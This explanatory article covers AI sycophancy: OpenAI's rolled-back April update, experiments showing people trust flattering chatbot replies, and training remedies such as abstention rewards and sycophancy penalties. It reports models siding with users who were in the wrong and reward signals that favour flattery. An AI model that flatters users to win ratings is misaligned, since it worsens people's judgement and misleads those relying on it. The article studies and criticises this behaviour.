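OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

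OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically checking for sycophancy, and no automated test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

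The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of this was the kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to get, so a flattering model should do well on such a test. OpenAI later concluded that the expert testers' impressions had pointed to a problem that its other tests missed.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then announced several changes:

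- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Faults such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could block a release, even when trials with users looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some users could volunteer to try models before release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. The account is still plausible. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the request, while paid raters who judge other people's requests don't have the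 same stake in being told they are right.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward signal, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

### Flattery and trust

People rate flattering advice more highly and trust its source more, even when it makes their judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. A 2025 preprint of the same title reported two experiments with 1,604 people.

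The researchers first selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In each case, other users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people talked with a model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives, and the model either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much endorsement changed average ratings on seven-point scales.

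| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make repairs | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, trust in the model's ability was 6% to 8% higher, trust in its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and willingness to return to it for similar questions 13% higher. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

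In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought it was an AI trusted the writer less and thought the reply was worse, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the reply changed their view of the dispute.

Some participants called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair". The influence was stronger among people who considered the adviser more objective, so a flattering reply may do the most harm to someone who takes it for an impartial opinion.

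The experiment compared approving replies with disapproving ones, because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approving. Some of the difference may therefore come from people resenting criticism, and the effect of flattery compared with balanced advice could be smaller. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the right. Because people were assigned a model at random, the two groups were presumably right about equally often, so their different levels of certainty can't both have been justified. But the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. It also measured only intentions after a single conversation. None of the three experiments trained a model on the ratings, but they show that doing so would reward flattery.

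### Rewarding correct answers and admissions of ignorance

Where an answer key exists, a developer can replace the vote with a check. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and a penalty of λ for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering earns more than declining on average when

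$$q-\lambda(1-q)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and only above 90% if the penalty is 9. Kalai and colleagues recommend that the tests developers compete on also penalize confident errors more heavily than admitting uncertainty.

The scheme works in experiments. *TruthRL* (2025), which uses a penalty of 1, reports significantly fewer hallucinations than other training methods and higher accuracy, with no loss on a separate set of mathematics problems. It gives "I don't know" a score of zero. When the researchers penalised that answer instead, the model hallucinated more, and when they rewarded it, the model declined to answer too often. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate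 reward for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The threshold in the formula works only if the model's estimate of *q* is right, and a model that is confidently mistaken will still answer. Users may also dislike the change. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person expressions of doubt made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. If a developer combined this scheme with thumbs ratings, the ratings would probably penalize the "I don't know" answers that the scheme rewards.

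There is no answer key for a quarrel with a friend, so flattery needs a different remedy. One option is to subtract points when a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. If the wrong answer in the 55% example were one that agreed with the user, the penalty would be 0.2, equal to the lead that raters had given it. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tried it in training. It also depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis.

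Another remedy is to use expert raters. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut the share of responses falling short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. However, OpenAI both set the standard and measured the improvement, and distress is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Experts are also too expensive to judge millions of ordinary answers.

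Developers can have a language model judge answers against written principles, but it may have the same bias as human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preferences from Google's Gemma, which judged answers against the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices rewarded sycophantic answers. Because this reward model scored each quality separately, the researchers could find the fault and penalize sycophancy instead. All three models they trained with this penalty then changed their feedback on a piece of writing less when users said they liked or disliked it.

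Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging and removing it. The corrected models scored direct wording higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on those they had got wrong. Their performance on a general test did not fall significantly. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which has no such simple direction.

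Correcting one bias can also create another. The developers of several newer reward models chose training data to remove the old preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested these models on mathematics problems and found that the models had overcorrected and were less likely to pick a correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that when developers correct a single bias, training may exploit a different one. A developer who stops rewarding length could therefore get shorter answers that are more confident or more flattering, and would need to measure length, confidence and flattery to find out.
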